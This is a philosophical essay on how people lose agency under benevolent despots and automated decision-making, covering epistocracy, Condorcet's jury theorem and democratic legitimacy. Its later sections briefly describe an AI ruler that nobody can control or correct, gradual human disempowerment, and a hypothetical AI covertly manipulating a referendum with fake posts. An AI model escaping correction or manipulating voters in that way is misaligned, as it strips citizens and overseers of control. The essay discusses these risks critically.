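# The loss of human agency under benevolent rule and automated decision-making

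## What human agency is and what it means to lose it

Human agency is the capacity to form one's own purposes and act on them effectively. A person exercises it when she picks a trade or turns down an operation, and a people exercises it together when it passes a law that then governs life in the country. Political philosophers have long argued that people lose part of this capacity when somebody else decides for them, even if the decisions are good. Older versions of the argument concern kind despots, expert rulers and bureaucracies. Newer versions concern decisions that governments and companies hand to automated systems, including those that use artificial intelligence (AI).

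The words "with effect" matter in the definition because a person can have the formal freedom to do something but lack the real freedom to do it. The capability approach is a school of thought that judges lives by what people are really able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes a woman who has the right to vote and whom nobody would stop from voting, but whose nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and who has no way to get there.

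### Better off and deciding less

Welfare, or how well a person's life goes for her, is separate from agency. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen treated the two as perspectives on a person, "neither of which can subsume the other". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice, working in some of the most dangerous places on earth without a steady income. She is worse off than she would have been, but she is pursuing a goal of her own.

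A person can also become better off while losing agency. Suppose a son takes over his elderly mother's bank account without asking her. He pays the bills on time, finds a better savings rate, and she ends the year richer. But she no longer decides what happens to her money, and if she wanted to give half of it to a cause he thinks foolish, she could not. The exchange may have been worth it, but to ask whether it was, we have to count her financial gain and her loss of agency separately.

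According to *Agency and capability expansion* (2014), Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher in Sen's own school, accepts that the concepts behind his distinctions are important but argues against using the distinctions themselves. The disagreement seems to be about how to classify the mother's loss, since she has lost control of her money on either view.

Losing agency also differs from feeling that one has lost it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats AI as an agent to which the state delegates power, and focuses on the psychological effects on individual citizens, particularly their sense of losing control over their own destinies. Such feelings matter for trust in government, but they are a rough guide to who holds what power. The subjects of a wise king may be content and feel no loss, while a citizen confused by a tax form may feel helpless despite keeping every right of appeal.

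### The good despot and the benefits office

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill examined a common saying of his day, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. For the sake of argument, he granted nearly everything: good laws, honest officials in every post, light and sensible taxes, and fair courts. He noted that such a ruler would have to know in detail how every branch of administration was working in every district, all within a twenty-four-hour day, or be able to pick out the few people fit to supervise the rest. Mill set even this difficulty aside, and argued that the people would still be living under "a will not their own".

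The despot discussed below is Mill's. He governs wisely and wants his subjects to flourish, but they cannot question, sanction or remove him. He is an example of benevolent unaccountable authority, a term that also covers a committee or a machine in the same position. Granting, as Mill does, that the despot is wise and well-meaning rules out incompetence and corruption, which are familiar reasons to dislike despots, so any remaining objection must rest on something else.

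The other case is more ordinary. A town office decides who receives disability support, and it could do so in three ways. An official could read each file and decide, a computer system could read the file and recommend an answer for an official to sign, or the system could decide alone and send the letter. Suppose, as generously as Mill did, that the system makes fewer mistakes than the officials and that everyone involved wants claimants to get what they are due. The office still holds power over the claimants. As the philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), whoever uses a system to allocate resources exercises power over the people who receive them and the people who do not.

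Some terms for the human's role in such arrangements come from the debate about military drones. A weapon has a human in the loop if it can fire only on a person's command. It has a human on the loop if it picks targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can override it. The human is out of the loop if no one oversees the weapon or can override it. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* extended these terms to public administration. By "algocracy" he means governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions, not computers seizing power.

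At the benefits office, an official who must sign each decision before it takes effect is in the loop. If the system decides alone, a supervisor who sees the decisions going out and can halt or reverse them is on the loop. If there is no such supervisor, humans are out of the loop. An official who decides directly from the file, without using the system, is the decision-maker.

The line between in-the-loop and on-the-loop systems is blurry. In Danaher's example of a tax authority, the in-the-loop system picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. The on-the-loop system constantly sorts data and issues recommendations or even court summonses, and officials choose whether to carry them out. By that standard, the signing official might count as on the loop. The label matters less than whether there is human oversight, meaning a person's power to review, stop or override an automated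 decision, and a signature does not guarantee that power. Danaher adds that if a system relies on factors too complex for humans to understand, the people in or on the loop may be unable to second-guess it.

### Ruling by right and answering for it

Self-government is collective agency in politics, in which the people bound by decisions have an effective part in making and changing them. Ancient Athens is the textbook example. Risse's *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy* describes how each of ten tribes sent fifty men, drawn at random, to serve for a year on a council that ran daily business and prepared the meetings of the citizen assembly. The citizens also governed many people who had no say, including women and the enslaved people who did much of the work that freed citizens to attend. Risse thinks a distinctive merit of democracy is that it gives each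 participant at least minimal ownership of common endeavours. But he notes that large modern states put this at risk because they need bureaucracies, which can develop dynamics of their own until citizens no longer see themselves as governing.

Authority is the standing to make decisions that others should treat as binding, whereas power is only the ability to affect other people. Lazar illustrates the difference with contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic. The apps worked properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not feed into the manual tracing that health services were doing. Lazar argues that this choice belonged to the public health authorities of the democracies concerned, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

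Legitimacy is what makes it rightful for a body or procedure to issue binding decisions, and philosophers disagree about where it comes from. Danaher sorts their views by whether they look to results, procedure or both. If only results matter, the benefits office is legitimate to the extent that support reaches the people who need it. On a purely procedural view, its legitimacy depends on whether claimants can understand the process and contribute to it. Danaher takes the mixed view because he thinks each pure view has odd implications. Cruelty to a witness could be justified by a more accurate verdict if only results mattered, while a pure proceduralist could accept a process that treats everybody with respect but reliably ends badly.

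Accountability means that those who decide must give reasons to the people affected and face consequences from them. The standard academic definition, given by Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is slightly wider. An actor must explain and justify his conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The usual example is a minister answering to parliament, which may call on him to resign. Bovens requires that consequences be possible because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. A despot who published full and honest reports of his decisions would therefore be transparent but not accountable.

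In Bovens's account of accountability, the forum an official answers to can be a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. A benefits official who must justify every payment to the finance department is accountable in this sense, yet claimants may have no way to make anyone explain a refusal. They need contestability, an effective way to challenge a decision and have it changed.

### Handing a decision over and giving it away

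Delegating a decision means giving it to another while keeping the power to set its terms, check it and take it back. Abdicating means giving up those powers as well. A patient who lets a surgeon choose the technique, but can still ask questions and go elsewhere, has delegated, while a king who signs over his crown has abdicated.

Political scientists analyse delegation as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent who does it. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, points out how ordinary this is: people delegate to doctors and schools all the time, and the doctor may pass part of the job to a specialist. It goes wrong, on his account, when three conditions hold together. The agent can act without getting consent first. The agent's interests conflict with the principal's. And the principal has no effective check, so that she cannot overturn the decision afterwards,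 perhaps because she lacks the expertise to judge it. The result is what economists call "agency losses", choices that are worse from the principal's point of view than they might have been. (The "agency" in that phrase is the agent's service to someone else and has nothing to do with human agency.)

The good despot is assumed to share his subjects' interests. McCubbins says that an agent with the same interests as the principal will likely choose an outcome the principal finds satisfactory, so agency losses in the economists' sense would be small or nil. Yet the despot needs no one's consent and no one can overturn what he does, so the people have lost all power over the decision.

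Scholars disagree about whether delegation tends to become abdication. Lupia and McCubbins (2000), in *Representation or abdication?*, report that many think it does, because agents have their own interests and principals know too little about them, but reject that conclusion themselves. Part of the reply is in McCubbins's account of the United States Congress, where legislators do not need to master an agency's technical work. They can wait for the people it affects to complain and then step in, which he calls "fire-alarm" oversight. A town council could supervise an automated benefits office this way, provided that claimants can tell when something has gone wrong and the council can still change the system.

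### Who loses agency, and what they lose

Agency can be lost by one person, like the mother with the bank account, or by most people to a few, as under the despot. Computing can shift agency to a few without any change of constitution. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that it lets fewer people have bigger effects on more of other people's choices. His example in *Automatic Authorities* is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts reoffending. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive can do so without them, because the company's choice between two understandings of fairness affects thousands of cases.

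A loss of agency can also be tiny for each person but large for the group. Lazar imagines someone who can shift every voter in an evenly split electorate by a fraction of a per cent. Each voter loses little agency, but the combined effect may change who wins the election.

Humanity as a whole could also lose agency. Even presidents and company owners would then have less influence over what happens next, so the agency most people lost would not pass to a powerful few. This is the loss that some writers on AI worry about when they discuss gradual disempowerment, a slow process in which institutions come to need people less and less.

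What people lose varies as well, and the two cases give examples of each kind.

| What people lose | Under the good despot | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Options: the courses of action open to them | He closes a trade that he judges harmful | Claimants must take a fixed package of support in place of money |
| A say: an effective part in the decision | Nobody votes on taxes | Claimants have no part in setting the criteria |
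| Standing: a position from which they can demand reasons | A petitioner gets a hearing only as a favour | The refusal letter gives no grounds and names no one to ask |
| Ability: the skill and knowledge to decide | After a generation, few subjects know how to run a ministry | Officials who only sign forget how to assess a claim |
| The power to reverse course | No procedure exists for removing him | The town has dismissed its caseworkers and cannot do without the system |

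A person can lose options, a say or standing without losing all three. A citizen on the losing side of a referendum may lose an option while keeping her say and her standing. Mill considered a despot who permits a free press and elected councils and lets towns run their own affairs. His subjects have plenty of options and something like a say, but they hold all of it "on sufferance", because he could take it back at any moment.

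### A ruler with a will and a system without one

The despot and the automatic benefits office raise the same question because we assume that both produce good results. Is anything wrong with people living under decisions that they did not make and may be unable to question or change, if those decisions are right? Lazar holds that the power of some people over others always faces a presumptive objection, on grounds of individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. He allows that enough good might override the objection, but he thinks that power fully meets it only if it has the right ends, follows the right procedures and is held by the right people.

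The clearest difference is that the despot has a will. His subjects know whose decision they are living under, even if they can do nothing about it. The benefits system may have no will, in which case a refusal reflects the will of the council that set the rules or the firm that built the software. Lazar's test is whether designers or deployers effectively control the system. If they do, it is their tool, and the people subject to it are really subject to them. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it runs too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to control, then perhaps the system itself exercises power, though Lazar says this would not make it conscious or morally responsible. An eligibility calculator that applies the council's published rules is plainly a tool, but a learned model that neither the council nor the vendor can steer is harder to classify.

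It is also possible that no one decides, which has no parallel under a despot. Lazar opens his chapter with a 1926 passage from the philosopher John Dewey about a tool that becomes master "not because it has a will but because man has not". A benefits office could drift into this condition if the council defers to the vendor, the vendor to the model, and the officials to the result on their screens. No one would then have decided how claimants ought to fare, because everyone would be following someone or something else.

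Automation also makes an all-seeing ruler less fanciful than in 1861, when Mill thought it an enormous concession to suppose one could exist. No king could follow every branch of administration in every district, but a system can process every file in the country overnight. It can still be misinformed, because files leave things out.

Seven mechanisms appear in arguments about how people lose agency under benevolent rule and automated decision-making. The first is exclusion from collective decisions on the ground that someone else would judge better. The second is subjection to unchecked power, which can trouble people even if the holder is kind. The third is opacity, which keeps people from understanding the grounds of a decision. Fourth, people's abilities may fade once others decide for them. Fifth, advice and guidance can shape people's wants, so that they choose freely among things someone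 else has taught them to prefer. Sixth, there may be no person or body that has to answer for the outcome. The seventh is delegation that people cannot reverse, either because they have given up the formal power to take the decision back or because they can no longer manage without whatever now makes it.

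## Whether a better judge should decide for everyone

Rulers have shut people out of common decisions for many bad reasons, but the argument that somebody else would decide better is a respectable one. It rests on concern for the people whom bad decisions hurt. If a town's residents vote to set disability support too low, disabled people go without money they need, and the fairness of the vote is little comfort to them.

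### When it makes sense to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one person should do as another says. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. The philosophical anarchist Robert Paul Wolff had argued in 1970 that nobody could. He thought each person has a duty always to act on her own moral judgement, and breaks that duty whenever she does something merely because the state ordered it.

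Raz answers with the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out along with the main objections. On this view, one person has authority over another if the other is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards common goods, but they can't easily work out what that share is, or trust everyone else to arrive at the same figure. By paying what the tax authority asks, they do what they already had reason to do.

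Raz adds that a directive replaces the subject's own reasons in her deliberation, so she does not weigh it against them. Some arithmetic shows why he thought this sensible, though it can sound servile. Suppose an adviser gets yes-or-no questions right 90% of the time, Anna gets them right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The adviser is right and Anna is wrong on 27% of questions, while Anna is right and the adviser is wrong on 7%. So when they disagree, the adviser is right about four times in five. If Anna overrules him whenever they disagree, she is still right only 70% of the time, as she would be without his advice. Raz did allow for disobedience when a mistake is clear, because a person can spot a glaring error without reconsidering the whole question.

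On this view, a state can have authority over some people and some matters but not others. A drug regulator may have authority over most people about doses but none over a pharmacologist who knows more than its staff do. Raz doubted that any state has all the authority it claims. He also thought that a state's best claim often rests on its ability to coordinate people, for example by deciding which side of the road they drive on, which takes no special wisdom. Still, his account supports deferring to an accurate benefits system. If the system makes fewer mistakes than the officials, an official who keeps overruling it on a hunch is failing the claimants.

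Raz added a limit, usually called the independence condition. As *The Service Conception* words it, conforming to the reasons at stake must be better than deciding for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example that fails this condition. A man called Alf would form better friendships by obeying a team of government psychologists than by choosing for himself, but he should still choose his own friends.

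Agency enters Raz's theory through this condition, but it is hard to say which matters the condition covers. It clearly covers friendship and marriage. Politics is harder, because a voter who helps to set the tax rate is deciding for millions of other people as well as for herself. The philosopher Jason Brennan emphasizes this point in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), which holds that people have basic rights to decide for themselves but "no basic rights to govern or decide for others". If he is right, the independence condition protects Alf's friendships but leaves the benefits office to whoever would run it best. A defender of self-government has to reply that a people can also have matters of its own, and that it is more important for its members to settle these together than to settle them correctly.

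Raz's account has a second weak point. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose instructions would make a client richer than her own choices would. She would be wise to follow them, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she do so, and she doesn't answer to him if she ignores them. Raz replied that people can have a duty to follow someone's directives even if that person has no right to rule. He could also say that the independence condition covers how people spend their money.

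The democratic theorist Thomas Christiano gives a more troubling example. George, who opposes the Nazis, accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory because he knows he will run it worse than any other candidate would. Obeying them best serves his own reasons, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Some of Raz's defenders add conditions to block this conclusion, such as requiring that an authority be trustworthy. The need for such conditions suggests that "you would do well to follow her" and "she may give you orders" are separate claims, and an argument for rule by a better judge has to establish both.

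### The argument for epistocracy

Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. The philosopher David Estlund coined the word in 2003, as *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* notes, but the idea has roots in Plato's *Republic*. Mill held a version of it. In the same book where he rejects the good despot, he proposes extra votes for the better educated.

Brennan's version is moderate. He would keep elections, parliaments and parties, but citizens would have to show that they are competent before they could vote.

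1. It is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects seriously, because of a decision that somebody made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way.
2. Governments make decisions of this kind all the time. They enforce them, and a great deal hangs on them.
3. In a democracy, voters ultimately hold this power.
4. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
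5. Universal suffrage therefore violates a right of the people who have to live with the results.
6. A system that is otherwise the same but admits only competent voters would do less injustice.

Brennan supports the first premise with three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts, another convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that no one should have to accept such a verdict, even if the defendant is guilty, because of how the jury reached it. He compares this to a doctor who chooses a drug by having a witchdoctor read letters in alphabet soup. The doctor wrongs the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one. The fact that most juries are competent doesn't make the verdict acceptable either.

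The jury analogy makes incompetence seem like a wrong done to somebody, but it is less useful as a guide to what to do about it. A court can dismiss a biased juror or order a new trial before twelve other people, whereas a country has no other electorate to turn to. *Against Democracy Epistocracy* disputes Brennan's fourth and sixth premises, arguing that he has not shown voters to be incompetent in the way that matters and that his remedy suffers from the same injustices he finds in democracy.

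Brennan claims only that epistocracy is less unjust than democracy, not that it is perfectly just. He thinks it would probably produce better results, but admits that nobody knows for sure. No modern democracy lets children vote, on the ground that they are not competent to, so he can fairly say that everyone already accepts a weak form of the principle.

### What Condorcet's theorem can and cannot do

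The argument moves from individual voters in the fourth premise to electorates in the fifth. That step can fail because a crowd of mediocre judges can together be an excellent judge, as the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785.

Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. An odd number *n* of voters each have the same probability *p* of voting for the correct option, and their votes are statistically independent. The probability that the majority is correct is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where *k* is the number of correct votes and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Condorcet showed that if *p* is above one half, the majority's probability of being correct rises as the number of voters grows and approaches certainty.

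Suppose *p* is 0.51, barely better than a coin flip. Among 1,001 voters, about 511 will be right on average, and luck typically moves that number up or down by about 16. A majority needs 501, only about 10 below the average, so ordinary bad luck can produce the wrong result, and the majority is right about 74% of the time. Among 10,001 voters, about 5,101 will be right on average, and luck typically moves that number by about 50. A majority needs 5,001, about 100 below the average, so the wrong result takes unusually bad luck, and the majority is right about 98% of the time.

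| Voters, each right with probability 0.51 | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 101 | about 58% |
| 1,001 | about 74% |
| 10,001 | about 98% |
| about 13,500 | about 99% |
| 1,000,001 | practically certain |

A judge who is right 99% of the time is more reliable than a majority vote of either the 1,001 voters or the 10,001, so this defence of democracy fails if the choice is between her and a small town. But on Condorcet's assumptions, a vote of about 13,500 people would match her, and a vote of a million would be more reliable than she is, even if each voter is barely better than chance. Anyone who wants her to decide for a whole country therefore has to challenge those assumptions, which is not hard to do.

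Independence is the least realistic of the jury theorem's assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". A secret ballot does not guarantee it, because voters who never influence one another can still be wrong for the same reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out, they read the same news and share a language and its concepts, so if one voter is mistaken, the others are more likely to be mistaken too.

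Suppose that the news is sound on nine questions in ten, and that each voter then has a 55% chance of being right. On the tenth question the news is misleading, and the chance drops to 40%. On average, a voter is still right 53.5% of the time, which is better than a coin toss. But a very large electorate will get only nine questions in ten right, and adding more voters will not help. The judge, who is right 99% of the time, does much better, provided she can avoid being misled by the same news.

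Theorists can restore independence by treating the shared evidence as given and asking how likely each voter is to be right in light of it. But the competence assumption then fails when the evidence is misleading, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Taking a majority vote makes error even more likely. If each voter has a 49% chance of being right, a majority of 10,001 voters has about a 2% chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes this as a tension between independence and competence, which are almost never both plausible at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. They point out that it also restores the importance of deliberation and education, which seem not to matter in Condorcet's version.

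Condorcet's jury theorem applies only where one option is correct by a standard that does not depend on the vote. It takes the two options as given, although whoever picks them may have more influence than all the voters. It does not justify giving everyone an equal vote. If some voters are known to be more reliable than others, giving the more reliable ones more weight is more accurate still, which is close to what Mill proposed. The theorem also does not consider whether people have a right to take part. A democrat who relies on it alone has no argument left for democracy if another way of deciding proves more accurate.

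### Whether the better judge exists, and who would choose it

People who favour a benevolent autocrat usually point to countries that grew rich under one. The economist William Easterly, whose *The Tyranny of Experts* (2014) traces the idea of a benevolent autocrat back to colonial officials, distinguishes the claim that autocrats in general are better than democratic leaders at producing rapid growth from the claim that the best autocrats outdo the best democrats. He finds that the evidence supports neither. He argues that leaders in general have no measurable effect on growth, and that autocrats have taken credit for growth they did not help create.

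In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues estimated that democratisation raises income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years. They used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 to compare those that became democracies with those that did not. Countries often democratise during an economic slump, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable, so they adjusted for how each country's income had been changing beforehand.

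Both findings bear on the choice a real country would face, but not on Mill's despot, who is assumed to govern well. A country that sets up an office without checks cannot ensure that a good ruler will fill it, and the average result does not look better than democracy's.

AI has a much shorter record, though on some tasks a more favourable one. The Metaculus Cup is a regular online tournament in which people forecast public events and are scored for accuracy. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company ManticAI finished eighth, ahead of most of the human entrants. AI systems have improved a good deal since then, so that result probably understates what they can do now. It is no longer fanciful to suppose that a machine could predict the effects of a policy better than a minister or an electorate can.

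Forecasting tournaments, though, score predictions against known outcomes, and most political questions can't be scored that way. Anyone can check in March whether unemployment rose above 5%, but not what it would have been under the budget that parliament rejected. No later event will reveal whether a town was right to spend more on disability support and less on its roads. A figure like "right 99% of the time" makes sense for the first kind of question and is very hard to establish for the second. For the third, it depends on what the town ought to care about.

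Somebody has to choose the judge's goals, because accuracy alone doesn't determine which errors are worse. Imagine two benefits systems that each handle 1,000 claims and get ten wrong. One refuses ten people who needed support, while the other pays ten who did not. The systems are equally accurate, but a claimant would strongly prefer that the council buy the second.

Somebody also has to choose the judge. If ordinary people do it, they need to be able to tell good judges from bad ones, which is part of the competence epistocrats say they lack. If experts do it, somebody has to choose the experts. One proposal would draw citizens by lot, narrow them to 21 through further rounds, and have those 21 write the legal definition of a competent voter. A critic will ask why people who can be trusted with that definition can't be trusted with a ballot. One answer is that it is easier to say what a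 good doctor should know than to know it. But the proposal still relies on people whom nobody has certified as competent to set the standard of competence.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Even if all of this could be solved and everybody agreed that a certain judge knew best, Estlund thinks it would not follow that she should rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims: that some political decisions are better than others by an independent standard, that some people know better than others which these are, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. He accepts the first two and rejects the third: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may be right that a diner at the next table should skip dessert, but that does not entitle her to take it away.

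Darwall's financial adviser already suggested as much. Estlund goes further and argues that an entitlement to rule must meet a "qualified acceptability requirement". Political power must have a justification that every qualified point of view can accept, where "qualified" excludes crazy or vicious views. He argues that no way of picking out the wise would meet this requirement. A rule that only university graduates may vote, for example, might select people who know more, but they may also share blind spots because of their class or race, or for reasons nobody has noticed yet. A sensible person could suspect this without being able to prove it. Universal suffrage does not require anyone to accept that others are wiser.

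Estlund does not think fairness is enough by itself. If it were, a country could decide by flipping a coin, which is as fair as a vote. He requires a democratic procedure to do better than chance at finding good decisions, but it only has to be the best of the procedures that pass his test of acceptability.

Brennan allows that epistocracy seems to violate the requirement, but says that universal suffrage violates the competence principle and that this is the greater injustice. The word "qualified" raises a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on authority identifies in all views that base legitimacy on what reasonable people could accept. A narrow definition of "reasonable" is itself controversial, while under a broad one people will not agree on anything. If Estlund defines "qualified" narrowly, he might exclude anyone who denies obvious expertise, and some form of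 epistocracy could then meet the requirement. Under a broad definition, some qualified people, including Brennan, may object to universal suffrage.

Christiano's argument, which does not depend on what anyone would accept, starts from the fact that people have to share one system of law, property and schooling but disagree about how to arrange it. No one can have their way entirely without someone else losing out, and each person is fallible and tends to mistake their own interests for everybody's. In these circumstances, he argues, a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can see. Because they disagree about what equal treatment requires, they cannot see it in the content of the laws, but they can see it in a procedure that gives each of them a vote and a fair chance to persuade the rest. Someone who overrides the result because she is sure she knows better puts her judgement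 above her fellow citizens' and so treats them as her inferiors.

Equality among citizens gives a majority vote its authority and also limits what the majority may decide. A majority that voted to strip a minority of its rights would destroy that equality.

Christiano's argument works better against the 99% judge than it may first appear. The judge might weigh everyone's interests with perfect fairness, and an engineer might even prove that a machine does so under some mathematical definition of fairness. But citizens who reject the definition would have no reason to be reassured, and the proof could not settle whether they were right to reject it. Critics ask why being able to see justice should take priority over having it. Christiano answers that people have a fundamental interest in seeing that their society treats them justly. That seems true, but a disabled person also has a fundamental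 interest in getting enough to live on, and if the two interests conflict, it is far from obvious that seeing justice should always take priority.

In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny starts from people's claim not to be anyone's social inferior, as a servant is to a master or a member of a low caste to one of a high caste. Such relations consist partly in one person having more power and authority over another than the other has over him. Political decisions are backed by force and have final authority over almost everything else, so unequal influence over them would set some people above others in a very serious way. If everyone has an equal opportunity to influence them, nobody is set above anyone else. This objection differs from the one about domination, which concerns another's power to interfere at will. It applies even to a kind despot, who still has more power and authority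 over his subjects than they have over him.

### A ruler who is nobody's superior

Kolodny's argument concerns relations between people, so it may not apply to rule by a machine. A river has the power to flood a valley, but the farmers who live there are not its social inferiors.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman challenges democratic theory by imagining a machine ruler he calls the algocrat. He cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans, 40% of Americans, 31% of Britons and more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. A chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built another called SAM. These don't impress Lechterman, because answering voters' questions is a small part of a politician's job. His algocrat has read everything ever digitised, including criticism that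 explains how those records are biased. It knows what citizens want, but it decides how much weight to give their wishes and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. Lechterman calls rule by such a machine "algocracy", a narrower use of the term than Danaher's.

Lechterman tries three defences of democracy against the algocrat. For people who value democracy only for its results, handing power to the algocrat would become "a moral obligation" if its results were reliably better and the worries about bias, hacking and manipulation had been overcome. People who value democracy for the sake of social equality do little better, because the algocrat does not live among its subjects or expect them to bow, and admitting that it is cleverer than everyone does not rank any person above another.

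This second step overlooks the people who trained the governing machine, maintain it and could in principle retrain it. If those people effectively control it, then on Lazar's test it is only their tool, and the old hierarchy returns. An algocrat that nobody controls would escape this objection, but nobody could correct it either, so its subjects would be relying on it having been right about justice when they gave up control.

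The third defence appeals to self-determination. Citizens of a democracy can see their laws as partly their own work, whereas under the algocrat they would live in a world someone else had made for them, even if it suited them well. Lechterman takes this defence seriously but doubts how important self-determination is, since many people might give it up in exchange for a large reduction in injustice.

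The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of another against the inhabitants' will and then governs them well. Most people feel that something is still wrong, and it can't be the quality of the government. Anna Stilz, who works on the ethics of territory, explains this by people's interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. Without such institutions, she thinks, large parts of people's lives can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp, and they may struggle to see themselves as running their own lives. Sceptics reply that real annexations are violent and unjust, and that this influences everyone's reaction to the imaginary one. They also point out that Stilz allows a state to override people who refuse to accept the basic requirements of justice. If good government is enough to make resistance unreasonable, her principle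 may only help to choose between equally good governments.

Even if the value of self-government were only a tie-breaker, it would matter, because it would count against an algocrat that was only slightly better than parliament. It probably counts for more than that. A people that turned down an algocrat in order to govern itself would not be making an obvious mistake if the result was slower trains and a clumsier tax code, but it would be if thousands of children died each year from a disease the machine could have dealt with. The arguments do not show how to weigh self-government against better results in the cases between these two, but the need to weigh them at all means that deciding together has some value beyond its results.

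### Predicting what people want

A defender of automation might try to keep both better decisions and self-government by having the machine find out what the people want and do it. It seems the people would then still be governing.

Writers have proposed several versions. César Hidalgo, a physicist, suggests giving every citizen a personal bot, trained on her own answers and data, that negotiates laws with everyone else's bots. Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", which Lechterman also discusses, would draw on data that people already produce, such as records of their purchases, searches and travel. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer called Multivac interviews one person chosen as voter of the year and uses the interview to work out who should run the country.

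One practical difficulty is that behaviour is a poor guide to what people value. Someone who spends three hours a night scrolling through bad news may strongly wish she didn't, and a government that gave her more of it because she scrolls through it would be ignoring that wish. People also want things that are cruel or based on mistakes, and public argument is one way they find this out. A system that infers their wants beforehand doesn't account for how the argument might change those wants.

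Better prediction would ease these problems without removing the main one. Suppose a bank can predict with perfect accuracy that a customer would sign a loan agreement. She still owes nothing until she signs, because signing creates the obligation. Similarly, a people takes a position and becomes responsible for it by voting, which a forecast cannot do for them. Until the count is over, voters can also surprise everyone, including themselves. If a forecast replaces the vote, they lose that chance, even in years when the forecast would have been right.

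Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, add that there may be nothing definite to predict. They argue that the will of a people does not exist in finished form before it is measured, and that every method of finding it involves a choice about what to look for. An opinion poll collects quick answers to fixed questions, on the assumption that a good sample represents the whole. The online platform Polis lets participants write their own statements and vote on each other's, then identifies statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. Different methods therefore produce different versions of the popular will. Revel and Pénigaud argue that these versions can be more or less reasonable, and that a people needs them to govern itself but should treat them as a guide and never as a binding decision.

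AI can also help people deliberate. The best-known experiment used the Habermas Machine, a system that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion on a question of British public policy. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the draft with the best predicted rankings overall. The members then wrote criticisms of it, and the system revised it.

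About 5,700 people took part in the studies. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The 56% preference is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. The models were also far weaker than those available in 2026, so the experiment is little evidence of how well a current system would mediate. Its design is still instructive because the system makes a small forecast of the popular will, predicting how people would rank the drafts instead of asking them. But the forecast only selects a draft, and the people whose views the draft is meant to express then read it and object to it.

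Revel and Pénigaud think this is roughly the right place for such tools, which can show people common ground they did not know they had, or a lasting disagreement, and prompt them to reconsider their own position in the light of other people's. They warn that officials may rely on the tools too much, treating a synthesis as the decision itself or using it to justify a decision they have already made. Reisman (2025), in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’*, similarly argues that AI can help people understand one another but "cannot bestow legitimacy", which has to come from the people who use it.

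Keeping the final vote in human hands is not a complete safeguard. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an essay on popular initiatives and referendums, the political scientist Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system, paid for by hidden backers, finds public anxiety about immigration and inflames it with posts that seem to come from neighbours. The system drafts a law for mass deportation, organises the collection of signatures in days and floods online forums with posts from invented mothers and retired soldiers. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. The scenario is not evidence, and Altman thinks measures such as watermarks on synthetic content and independent audits could help prevent it. But real citizens cast the votes in it, so a rule that only people may make binding decisions would not have stopped it.

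## Living under a ruler who is kind but unchecked

Kolodny objects to a kind despot because the despot ranks above his subjects. An older objection is that the despot makes them unfree. Whether he does depends on what freedom is, because on one common understanding, a kind despot's subjects could be freer than the citizens of a democracy.

### Three ideas of freedom

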